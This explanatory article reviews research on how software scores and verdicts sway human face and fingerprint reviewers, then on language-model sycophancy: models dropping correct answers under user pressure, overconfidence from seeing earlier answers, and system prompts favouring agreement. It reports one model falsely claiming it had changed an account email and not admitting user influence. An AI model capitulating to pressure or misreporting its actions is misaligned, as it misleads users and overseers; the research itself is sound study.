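British police have argued about this trade-off. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that tests had found bias in the Police National Database's software. They raised the threshold, but reversed the decision the next month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to police documents described in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the higher threshold had significantly reduced bias, but it had also cut the share of searches with potential matches from 56% to 14% and harmed "operational effectiveness".

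The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't measure how much useful information the police lost, because a search that returns only wrong faces still counts as having potential matches. In the table above, changing the false match rate from one in a million to one in 100 million removes a third of the culprits but 99% of the wrong faces. The share of searches that return anyone falls from almost all to at most 40 in 100. An officer might see that as a collapse in leads, even though most of the missing leads were false. Police could measure the real loss by repeating the searches from solved cases at both thresholds and counting how many culprits the stricter one misses that the looser one found.

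The Home Office defends the current system by citing tests in which the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. That figure covers only searches for people who were in the gallery, and it does not measure how often a returned face is the right one.

The Home Office also stresses that trained officers review the results. According to the documents, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. The Home Office has since bought the Idemia software, which it says police can use at settings with no significant demographic variation.

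UK police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an account of the inspectors' findings by the face recognition vendor CaraComp. That is well above the 56% in the earlier documents. The Home Office and police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey their threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether a lower threshold, different software or better pictures caused the increase.

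### Deciding what the reviewer sees

An agency's settings also affect how the list looks. Garvie writes that lists can contain a few hundred candidates and may show their arrest histories. The agency's presets can determine whether the software hides the scores or displays them, for example as percentages, whole numbers or stars. According to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025), the 93% in the Dillon case came from a system that runs Idemia algorithms. In the British test of Idemia software, by contrast, the thresholds were in the thousands.

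A long list gives the reviewer more chances to find a likeness. Garvie cites New York police records of a case in which police investigated and eventually charged a suspect whom the software had ranked 319th for similarity to the person in the probe image. The suspect may still have been guilty, since rankings based on a poor picture can be unreliable. But the ranking gave police no reason to choose this person over the 318 candidates ranked higher.

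## How machine scores and labels sway the person who checks them

A reviewer checking a candidate list usually sees the software's ranking, and sometimes a score or a verdict. To find out how this information affects the reviewer's decision, researchers have changed it while keeping the images the same.

### The first print on the list

Fingerprint examiners use similar software, called an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS), which searches a database for prints that resemble one from a crime scene and lists the candidates from most to least similar. In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) moved the true match up or down such lists and gave the lists to 23 examiners as part of their normal casework. The examiners received 3,680 lists that each required 15 comparisons, for a total of 55,200.

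*Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011), a longer report on what appears to be the same experiment, states that some lists did not contain the true match. On the others, the match was first, last or close to one end. Examiners were more likely to make false identifications at the top of the list, and they made such errors even when the true match was further down. The match's position also affected how often they wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive. Stewart and Kukucka add that examiners spent more time on whichever print came first. However, the scores of the matching prints had no effect on the examiners.

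Examiners have good reason to expect a match at the top of the list, because most matches in ordinary searches appear there. The experiment removed this pattern, so it can't show how often favoring the first print causes errors in ordinary work. But this habit is risky when the culprit's prints are not in the database, because the first print is then only the closest lookalike, and the examiner requires less evidence to call it a match.

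Seeing a candidate can change how examiners judge the crime scene print. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim asked examiners whether crime scene prints were suitable for comparison. Examiners were more inclined to say yes when they saw the print beside one from a different person than when they saw it alone, even if the print was highly unsuitable. A search that returns only wrong candidates could therefore encourage an examiner to attempt a comparison that the print is too poor to support.

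### How a verdict changes the decision

In some tasks, such as checking passports, the software compares just two faces and gives a verdict. In the experiment introduced in the first section, Howard and colleagues tested whether such a verdict influences people more if they think it comes from a computer. They gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces and two easy pairs of celebrities. They excluded 33 people who got the celebrities wrong.

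About a third of the volunteers saw no labels. The others saw a green "same person" label or an orange "different people" label on each pair, and the booklet attributed the labels to either a computer or a human. Each pair was marked "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about the right answer.

The labels still swayed the volunteers, who wrongly accepted 25% of the different-person pairs when the label was "same person" and 17% when it was "different people".

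Before the task, 18% of participants asked about other people said they did not trust them to identify someone, while 8% of those asked about computers said they did not trust computers to do so. But labels from computers and humans had almost the same effect. Switching the label from "different people" to "same person" raised false acceptances by 8.7 percentage points when it came from a computer and 8.3 points when it came from a human. In this task, at least, automation bias looks like part of a general tendency to lean towards any earlier verdict. A colleague who knows the first examiner's answer before checking an identification may be swayed in the same way.

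Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, tested whether a supposed expert's verdict would sway people's own judgments. Their 195 online participants watched short videos, similar to surveillance footage, of a person walking down a corridor. After each video, they read that a super-recognizer, someone with exceptional ability to recognize faces, had matched the next picture to the person in the video, had not matched it, or had seen neither the picture nor the video. They then saw the picture and decided for themselves whether it showed the same person. The super-recognizer was fictional, and half the verdicts were wrong.

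The two experiments had similar results. The first three rows of this table come from the face pairs and the last three from the videos. The d′ and criterion values for the videos are approximate, because they are calculated from the average scores in each condition.

| Earlier verdict | Yes answers to true pairs | Yes answers to false pairs | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
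| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |
| Super-recognizer: match | 84% | 25% | 1.66 | −0.14 |
| None | 82% | 21% | 1.72 | −0.07 |
| Super-recognizer: no match | 76% | 17% | 1.66 | 0.14 |

In both cases, the verdict changed how much evidence people needed to call two faces a match (the criterion) much more clearly than it changed how well they could tell matches from non-matches (d′). They needed less evidence when told that the faces matched and more when told that they didn't.

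This helps settle a disagreement about the cause. Fysh and Bindemann found in 2018 that wrong labels made people less accurate, and suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces. If so, labels should lower d′. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, d′ was slightly lower with "same person" labels, but the difference could be due to chance. Another measure of discrimination, which uses the whole rating scale, was almost identical with and without labels. Labels may still distract people slightly, but that can't explain why the two labels pushed answers in opposite directions.

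Telling reviewers to disregard a machine's verdict may not stop it from swaying them. Fysh and Bindemann told some participants to ignore the labels, but the labels still influenced them.

The full-step shift on the seven-point scale mentioned in the first section occurred only near the middle of the scale. There, the same impression of likeness could lead to "not sure" with one label and "somewhat certain" that it was the same person with the other. Across all 12 pairs, the average rating moved by 0.39 of a point, and the shift was statistically significant for six pairs. A label is therefore most likely to change the answer of someone who is undecided.

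When the super-recognizer had supposedly rejected a true match, accuracy fell from 82% to 76%. It fell from 79% to 76% when the super-recognizer had supposedly accepted a false match, but that drop could be due to chance. The second error is more worrying for police work because it can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. People misled in this way were about as confident as those who had received no verdict.

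Curley and colleagues conclude that being good at recognizing faces doesn't protect people from this bias. Their evidence is weak. Only one of their 195 participants scored high enough on a standard test to count as a super-recognizer. Scores on that test also didn't predict accuracy in the experiment overall, so it may have been a poor measure of the ability the task required.

### Scores and criminal records

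To test whether scores and biographical details sway examiners, Stewart and Kukucka recruited 149 adults online to act as facial examiners. Each participant was asked to review two searches, each with a surveillance picture from a real case and three lookalikes the researchers had found on the internet. All the lookalikes were presumably innocent, so the right answer was always "none of them".

One search came with the randomly assigned scores described in the first section, and the other came with the randomly assigned details about each man's past.

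| Randomly assigned information | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of misidentifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison when the crime occurred | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed how similar the faces seemed but not whom people picked. With the biographical details, the similarity ratings differed only slightly, but the man with the criminal record drew about half of the misidentifications. The figures for picks exclude everyone who correctly picked nobody, which leaves 110 people in the search with scores and 84 in the one with biographical details.

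Twenty-two people picked a man who was supposedly in prison at the time of the crime. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed he had been in prison but not when, and so mistook his alibi for a criminal record.

The experiment can't show that a criminal record sways people more than a score does, because the two searches also differed in the race of the faces. The search with scores used only White faces, the other used only Black faces, and 69% of the participants were White. People find it harder to compare faces of another race, and difficult comparisons are more vulnerable to bias, so race could explain the difference in results.

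The experiment might also have missed a real effect of the scores. Even 84 may sound like a good match, so the three scores may have given people little reason to reject any candidate. Also, 110 choices are too few to reliably detect a small preference. If the true rate of choosing the top-scored candidate were 40% among people who chose someone, with the rest split evenly between the other two, an experiment of this size would detect the preference only about one time in four.

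None of the lists in the experiment included the culprit, so it measured only one kind of error, mistaking an innocent person for the culprit. A real score carries some information and might help people pick the culprit when he is on the list. Most participants also did badly on a memory check, and only 21 made fewer than two mistakes about six simple statements. Stewart and Kukucka argue that the true bias could be larger, because inattention tends to weaken such effects and real searches return closer lookalikes. But inattention could also have strengthened the bias if people who didn't bother to study the faces relied on the text instead.

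The participants were not professional examiners, and there is some evidence that professionals are more cautious about declaring a match. But many people who use face recognition at work have little training. According to a US government report cited by Stewart and Kukucka, only 5% of FBI agents who used the technology had completed formal training in it, and untrained users at seven agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

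### More certainty without better judgment

A score could still be useful if it warned reviewers about doubtful verdicts. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, in the last of three preregistered experiments (the plans were published before data collection). They showed 75 people 160 pairs of faces, each with a verdict of "match" or "mismatch" from Facenet, an openly available face recognition model. For half of the pairs, participants also saw a similarity rating as a percentage. Participants judged each pair on a six-point scale from "definite mismatch" to "definite match".

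People were slightly more accurate, by about 1%, and more certain of their answers when they had the ratings. The gain in accuracy came only from pairs that the model had judged correctly. When the model was wrong, the ratings did not help people reject its judgment, but still raised their certainty by about as much as when it was right.

If an agency adds a percentage to each verdict, its reviewers could express more confidence in their mistakes. They may not notice the change, since participants who were asked about their general confidence after each set of pairs did not report more of it when they had seen the ratings.

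People could have used the ratings to spot likely errors, because most of the model's errors had values close to the cut-off between a match and a mismatch. Perhaps people need to know where the cut-off is, but even that may not be enough. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) told participants that the cut-off was 0.50 and gave the system's two errors values of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the cut-off than those of any other pair. People who saw the values did not differ significantly in accuracy from people who saw only the verdicts.

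Showing a similarity value without a verdict may be better. Kokje and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Mueller and colleagues in which people who saw only the value gave less biased, but no more accurate, answers than people who saw only a verdict. They suggest that people trust a verdict more when a value appears beside it, while a value alone encourages them to weigh the evidence.

### People with machines, and machines alone

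Despite these biases, advice from an accurate system usually makes people more accurate. Carragher and Hancock measured the improvement in five preregistered experiments. Participants first decided on their own whether each of 84 pairs of faces showed the same person, then judged another 84 pairs with a verdict from a simulated system. In each set, half the pairs matched. The researchers based the system's verdicts on those of a real program but added errors, because the program made none on this test.

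| System | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very accurate, verdict only | 97.6% | 75% | 83% |
| Very accurate, verdict and similarity value | 97.6% | 76% | 87% |
| Accurate, and people knew how accurate | 92.9% | 77% | 84% |
| Accurate, but people did not know how accurate | 92.9% | 74% | 81% |
| Poor, and people knew how accurate | 54.8% | 74% | 74% |
| Poor, but people did not know how accurate | 54.8% | 76% | 75% |
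| Wrong only on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75% | 83% |
| Wrong only on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 77% | 83% |

Every system that was right more than 90% of the time made people more accurate, but they would have done even better by copying its answers. In the first experiment, the system judged 82 of the 84 pairs correctly, while people with its help judged an average of 70 correctly. They must therefore have overruled at least 12 of its correct answers on average.

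They also failed to catch many of the system's errors. When the system was wrong, accuracy was lower with its verdict than without it, by about 5 percentage points on same-person pairs and about 15 points on different-person pairs. These figures come from only four pairs, but Carragher and Hancock found the same pattern in the last experiment, where the systems made more errors.

One system in that experiment made mistakes only on pairs that about nine in ten people or more normally get right. If participants had corrected those obvious errors and otherwise followed the system, they would have been almost perfect. Instead, they did no better than people whose system failed on hard pairs, and their accuracy on the easy pairs fell when the system was wrong.

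More encouragingly, the poor system, which was barely better than a coin toss, did not make people significantly less accurate, even when they knew only that it would be right on "most" trials. They seem to have noticed, at least partly, that its verdicts were unreliable.

Kokje and colleagues likewise found that people given a system's advice did not, as a group, outperform the system alone. In their first experiment, 94 people, mostly students, received advice from a system that was right about 93% of the time. The researchers either described the system as 95% accurate, described it as 70% accurate, or gave no figure. Advice helped most when people had no figure, but the differences between the three conditions could be due to chance.

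Participants were 19% more accurate when the computer's advice was right than when it was wrong. Part of this gap may arise because pairs that a computer gets wrong can also be hard for people. Carragher and Hancock avoid this problem by comparing accuracy on the same pairs with and without advice.

In the condition without a stated accuracy, 40 of the 94 participants scored higher than the system when they had its advice, but 30 did so without any advice. Each score came from only 48 pairs, so some of these people were probably lucky. Kokje and colleagues also cite a later study by Carragher and colleagues, in which the participants who matched or beat the system with its help had scored higher than the others when unaided.

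### How much a reviewer can add

Some arithmetic shows why it is so hard for a team to beat an accurate machine. Suppose a system judges 41 out of 42 pairs correctly (97.6%), and the reviewer has a d′ of 1.65, about average for the unaided participants in the first two experiments. Suppose also that half of all pairs match, and that the pairs the system gets wrong are no harder for the reviewer than the others.

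If the system's verdict is "same", the odds are 41 to 1 that it is right. The reviewer should overrule it only if the faces look so different that this impression is at least 41 times more likely with different people than with the same person. That means setting the criterion at:

c = −ln(41) / 1.65 ≈ −2.25

With this criterion, the reviewer would overrule only about one in 1,000 correct verdicts, but would catch only about 8% of the wrong ones. Even a reviewer who weighed the verdict perfectly would therefore raise average accuracy only from 97.6%, for the system alone, to 97.7%.

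The labels in the experiment by Howard and colleagues were worthless, but they still moved people's criterion by about 0.1 in either direction. The very accurate system justified a shift about 20 times as large, and people followed it much less than they should have. Following a machine too much and following it too little are compatible findings, because people seem to give some weight to any verdict but adjust that weight far too little for the quality of the source.

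A reviewer can add more to a weaker system. If the system is right 75% of the time and the reviewer alone would be right 80% of the time, the same calculation gives a team accuracy of 84%. The reviewer's contribution also depends on making different mistakes from the machine's, but the two often make similar ones. Carragher and Hancock found that same-person pairs with low similarity scores from the program also tended to be hard for people (a correlation of 0.56). The link between high scores and human error was weaker for different-person pairs (0.27).

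Combining a person's judgment with a machine's can work better than showing the person the machine's answer. Carragher and Hancock cite research by Phillips and colleagues (2018) in which a combination of human and machine judgments was more accurate than either alone. The person doesn't know the machine's answer, and a formula rather than the person sets how much weight each judgment gets. This procedure would still need a way for someone to flag a glaring error, such as a match between people who obviously look different.

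### What this means for human review

These comparisons come mostly from tasks in which a machine decides whether two faces match. Such tasks are a fair model of a passport gate, but many police searches work differently enough to make them a poor model there. A search without a threshold returns a list of faces and no verdict for the reviewer to copy, so the reviewer must decide whether to reject every face on the list.

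People often make mistakes when they check the lists of possible matches that face recognition software produces. Carragher and Hancock describe a 2015 study in which White and colleagues used commercial software to find the eight faces most similar to each probe image. Participants found the right person in only 45% of the lists that included them, and correctly rejected only 45% of the lists that didn't. Passport officers who used such software at work also made errors on more than half of the lists. In a separate study, Heyer and colleagues found that both novices and professionals made more mistakes with longer lists.

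Passport checks have a different problem, because impostors are rare. In the second experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 78 people judged pairs of faces, of which 50%, 10% or 5% showed different people. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, but people became more willing to answer "match" when mismatches were rare. This is sensible if the aim is to be right as often as possible, but less so if the reviewer's job is to catch the few impostors the machine missed. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of such a reviewer's work, and an agency would learn more by counting how many of the machine's errors the reviewer catches.

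Reviewers may catch more errors if they see fewer cases. Kokje and colleagues suggest that a system could send reviewers only uncertain cases, since its errors tend to have scores near the cut-off. Reviewers would then miss errors with high scores, however, and if they knew why they had received a case, they might treat that as a hint.

Police and courts should also be careful about treating a reviewer's agreement as independent confirmation. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, a yes answer had a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 without a label (70% divided by 19%), but only 2.9 with a "same person" label (72% divided by 25%). If the odds were even beforehand, these ratios would give probabilities of 79% and 74%, so the label alone weakens the evidence only modestly.

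Shared mistakes can weaken the reviewer's agreement as evidence much more. On Carragher and Hancock's hardest different-person pairs, 40% to 47% of unaided people wrongly answered "same". Suppose a machine's false matches are about this hard, and reviewers accept 45% of them and 72% of its true matches. The reviewer's agreement then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, which raises a 50% chance of a true match to 62%. If an investigator reads that software found a match and a person confirmed it, they could easily think the evidence is much stronger.

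None of the face experiments described here tested how machine verdicts affect trained forensic examiners. These examiners may take weeks over a comparison, and the best of them are much more accurate than the public. But the fingerprint examiners who favored the first print on a list were working professionals, so training alone probably isn't a complete defense. Hiding the machine's rank, score and verdict until the reviewer records a judgment would at least show how much of the reviewer's agreement with the machine came from the images.

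## How users and deployers change the confidence a language model states

A face recognition program gives the same two pictures the same score every time an analyst compares them, but a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may drop a correct answer because a user objects. It may also become more confident in an answer just because that answer appears earlier in the conversation. Deployers can affect the model's answers and tone through the system prompt, the instructions it receives before the user's first message.

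### Changing an answer, conceding a point and changing confidence

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong, but researchers measure it in different ways. If a model says that Canberra is the capital of Australia and the user insists that it is Sydney, the model might switch to Sydney. It might also call Sydney an understandable guess but still answer Canberra, or keep its answer but state it with less confidence, as "probably Canberra".

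Any of these can happen without the others. A model can switch to Sydney and sound completely certain, so someone who reads only its last message would see no sign that a user had talked it out of the right answer. Some studies measure none of the three. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which compares research methods, describes a 2023 study design that put an invented biography of the user before an opinion question and counted how often the model agreed with the user's view. The question had no correct answer, and the model hadn't answered it before.

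Most recent experiments count how often models adopt a suggested answer, partly because the confidence models state can be uninformative. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) hoped to sort questions by the models' stated confidence, but gave up because the figures mostly fell between 83 and 99, even for incorrect answers.

Pressure can also lower a model's confidence. When a question has only two possible answers, lowering confidence in one raises confidence in the other. Suppose a model is justifiably 80% sure of the right answer. If a user objects without giving a reason and the model's confidence drops to 30%, its confidence in the wrong answer rises from 20% to 70%. The model is then underconfident in the right answer and overconfident in the wrong one, by 50 points each.

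### Seeing its own answer, and hearing another

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured how far a model's confidence moves in each direction. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. They then sent it a message with an answer supposedly from another model, which agreed with Gemma's answer, contradicted it or was blanked out. The message also gave the other model's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The researchers had invented this other model, so they could choose its answers.

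Experimenters can delete an answer from the text a language model reads, whereas they can't make a person forget one. In half the conditions, the researchers replaced the model's first answer with "xx" before asking for a final one. They compared the model's final confidence in that first answer with the confidence Bayes' rule would justify, given the model's initial confidence and the adviser's accuracy. The table shows the average difference in percentage points.

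| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agreed | +5 | +9 |
| Disagreed | −30 | +9 |

With no advice and its first answer hidden, the model was almost perfectly calibrated. Showing it that answer made it overconfident by 21 points, although it had received no new information. Across all the advice conditions, the model changed its answer in 13% of trials when its first answer was visible and 33% when it was hidden.

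In a separate test, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even. It changed 75% of the wrong answers that the researchers had planted as its own, but only 9% of its real answers, which were right, so it was not simply copying what it had written. Seeing its earlier answer made Gemma less likely to change it, but this effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to a different model.

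*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind of effect from sycophancy because it can occur when the user expresses no opinion. A user who asks a model to elaborate several times without adding evidence might therefore get a more confident answer without having any better reason to believe it.

Disagreement had the opposite effect. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, on average, while supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. Suppose the model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to:

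(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

It should therefore keep its answer. A fall 2.6 times as large would leave its confidence below 40%, and it would switch.

The model even followed advice that was no better than a coin toss. When an adviser with 50% accuracy on two-option questions disagreed with it, the model changed its answer more than half the time unless its confidence in its first answer was at least 77%.

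When the model could see its first answer and the adviser disagreed, the two errors partly cancelled out and left it overconfident by nine points. Kumaran and colleagues calculate that it still gave opposing advice about twice the weight it deserved, and it would be far too confident if nobody objected. A developer who checked only this condition might wrongly conclude that the model weighed criticism fairly well.

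They suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential. They add that deference can't be the whole explanation, because a model that simply deferred to others would also overreact to agreement.

The study is a limited guide to everyday chats. The adviser was another model with a known accuracy, whereas a user is a person whose accuracy the model usually doesn't know. The researchers also calculated confidence from the probabilities that the model assigned to each option. A model could say "definitely" whether the probability was high or low, so these results don't show how sure it would have sounded. GPT-4o and a larger Gemma model showed the same two biases, but all the models tested are now old.

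### Telling good corrections from bad ones

Users are sometimes right, so a model that never gives way to them is no better than one that always does. To separate good judgment from stubbornness, Basta and colleagues used d′ and the criterion, the two measures from signal detection theory that researchers use for face reviewers.

One study tested seven models in fields such as law, health, science and mathematics, using only questions that a model answered the same way four times. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer if the model had been right, and for the right answer if it had been wrong, with the same wording in both cases. A hit is when the model changes a wrong answer to the right one, and a false alarm is when it changes a right answer to the wrong one.

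These are the results for GPT-6 Luna Pro, an OpenAI model. The last column is the likelihood ratio of a concession, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

| What the user did | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed | 39.5% | 2.8% | 1.63 | 1.08 | 14 |
| Claimed expertise | 55.5% | 5.3% | 1.72 | 0.73 | 10 |
| Cited a textbook | 69.7% | 14.0% | 1.58 | 0.28 | 5 |
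| Kept repeating the answer | 82.8% | 21.3% | 1.72 | −0.07 | 4 |

The model's ability to tell good corrections from bad ones (d′) hardly changed, and the small differences are well within the margin of error. But its criterion fell steadily, so it changed its answer on less and less evidence. A concession also became weaker evidence that the user was right. If the user and the model were equally likely to be right beforehand, a concession after plain disagreement would raise the chance that the user was right to 93%, while a concession after repetition would raise it to 80%.

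The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because users who repeated themselves had up to five turns, while the others had three. The two extra turns may explain some of the additional concessions. But users who claimed expertise and users who cited textbooks both had three turns, and the gap between their criteria is probably too large to be due to chance.

The value of d′ is also hard to interpret because each model's right and wrong answers came from different questions, and the ones it got wrong were probably harder. A model may have given up wrong answers more readily because it was less confident in them, without recognizing that the user's objection was valid. Basta and colleagues therefore describe d′ as a measure of how the models behaved on these questions, not as direct evidence that they can recognize a valid correction.

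### How far the parallel with face reviewers goes

In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, seeing someone else's verdict on a pair of faces changed people's criterion (how readily they said yes) much more than their d′. GPT-6 Luna Pro shows the same pattern, as does GPT-6 Luna, a version that reasons less before answering. Neither the people nor the models could check the outside opinion they were given.

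The parallel is weaker for other models. Citations lowered d′ in four of the seven, and lowered the criterion too in three of those four. For DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model tested with its reasoning switched off, d′ fell from 0.68 under plain disagreement to −0.45 with a citation. It gave up 97% of its right answers when the user cited a textbook that did not exist, and 93% of its wrong answers when the user cited a real one. The exact value of d′ means little at rates so close to 100%, but the model was clearly not using the citation to tell right from wrong. Meta's older Llama 3.3 70B gave up its answer in at least 96% of conversations under every kind of pressure, whether or not the user was right.

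The tasks also differ. Face reviewers saw the verdict before they decided, while the models had already answered when the simulated users responded. The labels influenced reviewers in both directions and could make them more cautious, whereas the simulated users only pressed the models to change their answers.

A model that changes its answers under pressure may still refuse to take a prohibited action. Basta and colleagues also had each model act as a customer support agent that was allowed to change an account's email address only after the system confirmed the user's identity. In 960 conversations per model without valid verification, five of the seven models, including both GPT-6 models and Llama, never broke this rule. The rule was explicit and the models could check whether the user had met it, whereas a model rarely has such a clear test for a disputed fact.

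Ministral 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, made a different mistake by reporting, in 20% of the conversations with verified users, that it had changed the address when it had not. No one had pushed the model towards a wrong answer, and a user would have had no reason to doubt the message.

A reviewer cannot always find out about user pressure by asking the model. After each conversation, the researchers asked the model whether the user's message had changed its answer. Most models usually acknowledged the user's influence, but Ministral 8B did not in 31% of the cases where it had abandoned a right answer. These figures are rough because human coders often disagreed about how to classify the explanations.

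### Does the question or the tactic matter more?

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested what makes models adopt a user's answer. They asked eight models, with reasoning switched off, 200 questions each. After the first reply, the user pushed an answer three times, either by plain repetition or with one of 12 additions, such as a fallacious argument or an expression of despair. The type of question made an enormous difference:

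| Type of question | Conversations in which the model ended up with the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Established facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue rules out the user's answer | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where several clues are needed | 29.7% |
| Quantities that nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

The researchers then measured how much worse they could predict the outcome if they ignored each factor. Their full statistical model scored 0.52. Ignoring the type of question lowered the score by 0.49, ignoring which AI model was answering lowered it by 0.14, and ignoring the tactic lowered it by less than 0.01. These losses add up to more than 0.52 because the factors interact. Plain repetition worked slightly better than fallacies or emotional appeals.

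On the harder puzzles, models adopted the user's answer in 36% of conversations when they could not solve the puzzle themselves, but in only 4% when they could. Most of these concessions therefore came when the model had not worked out the answer itself. When two of the models reasoned at length before answering, they solved nearly all of these puzzles and never adopted the user's answer.

A model that can't solve a problem may have good reason to give the user's answer some weight. But it risks presenting that answer as established, so a user who asks for a second opinion could get their own guess back with the model's apparent endorsement.

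*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this account, because it found that the form of pressure matters a great deal. The study tested five models that interpret images, using clock faces, pathology slides, mathematical figures and photographs designed to reveal stereotypes. When the pressure came in the same message as the question, a flat statement of the wrong answer succeeded 58% of the time on average, claimed authority 45%, a supposed consensus 40%, a stated belief 30% and an expression of conviction 24%.

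Yang and colleagues kept the sentence pushing the answer the same in every message and changed only the words in front of it, while Islam and colleagues changed the sentence itself. In both studies, the bare assertion did at least as well as more elaborate persuasion. In the image study, signs of yielding in the models' reasoning also varied with the type of question, from 16% for the stereotype photographs to 64% for the pathology slides.

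How much a factor explains also depends on how widely the researchers vary it. Question type will look more important when the questions range from basic facts to personal choices than when every question has a right answer. The figure of less than 0.01 for tactics is therefore specific to those tactics and questions.

The results for pathology slides may also overstate the effect of pressure. The questions were yes-or-no, and Islam and colleagues kept every one that a model answered correctly once. A model that guesses will be right half the time, and if it guesses again, it will give the user's wrong answer half the time even without pressure. Basta and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring four identical answers.

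All five image models reasoned before answering and still often gave in to pressure, so reasoning is not a complete defense. It seems to help when a model can work out the answer. Islam and colleagues took cases where a model had given in to every kind of pressure and replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had produced without pressure, leaving the user's claim in place. This restored 79% of the answers about mathematical figures but only 31% of those about pathology slides, where the answer depends more on how the model reads the image.

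### Sounding certain

In 2025, language models were often less likely to reject a false or controversial claim when the user sounded confident. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, asked 17 models about such claims, sometimes tentatively ("Could it be true that...") and sometimes firmly ("I firmly believe that..."). The user's tone significantly affected ten of the models, and firmer wording made them worse at rejecting the claims, by up to 15%.

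In newer results, models often yield less when the user sounds more certain. The GPT-6 models that Basta and colleagues tested conceded less often when the user's wording was stronger, and expressing conviction was the least effective tactic on four of the five models that Islam and colleagues tested. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as what to name a cat. On average, they said yes 41% of the time to "Luna is the better choice, right?" but 68% of the time to "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" In most model families, adding "right?" made older models agree more than they did with a neutral question, but made newer models agree less.

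The newer models' resistance doesn't extend to every phrasing. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models, including those that resisted "right?". Parikh concludes that those models react to a particular way of asking, and warns that a test with fixed wording could make a model seem to resist pressure when it still gives way to other phrasings.

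In Yang and colleagues' experiment, 84% of the concessions that lasted to the end first appeared after the first push. A user who asks only once whether the model might be wrong may therefore have most of the effect that repeated pushing would have.

### Brevity, warmth and agreement

Deployers rarely argue with a model, but their instructions apply to every conversation. Le Jeune and colleagues tested an instruction that seems harmless, a request for short answers. Compared with neutral system prompts, prompts such as "Answer the question briefly" made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with a drop of up to 20%. Rejecting a false premise takes more words than accepting it, so a model with little room may answer without correcting it. The test dates from May 2025, and its results may not apply to current models, particularly those that reason at length before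 writing a short answer.

A warm tone can have a similar drawback. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute trained five models to sound friendlier and more empathetic. According to *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the warmer models were about 40% more likely than the originals to reinforce a user's false belief, especially if the user expressed sadness. Some models trained to be colder did as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth, not the additional training, was the cause. A deployer who only asks for a warm tone in the system prompt might see a smaller effect or none, since the researchers produced the warmth through training.

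The system prompt alone can still greatly change how a model responds. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with three sets of instructions and with no special instructions. The model answered ordinary knowledge questions and, in a separate test, questions about common misconceptions while a simulated user argued for another answer.

| Instructions to the model | Right answers without pressure | Right answers under pressure |
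|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy above agreement | 53% | 82% |
| None | 54% | 60% |
| Be supportive and disagree gently | 54% | 45% |
| Put agreement above accuracy | 54% | 9% |

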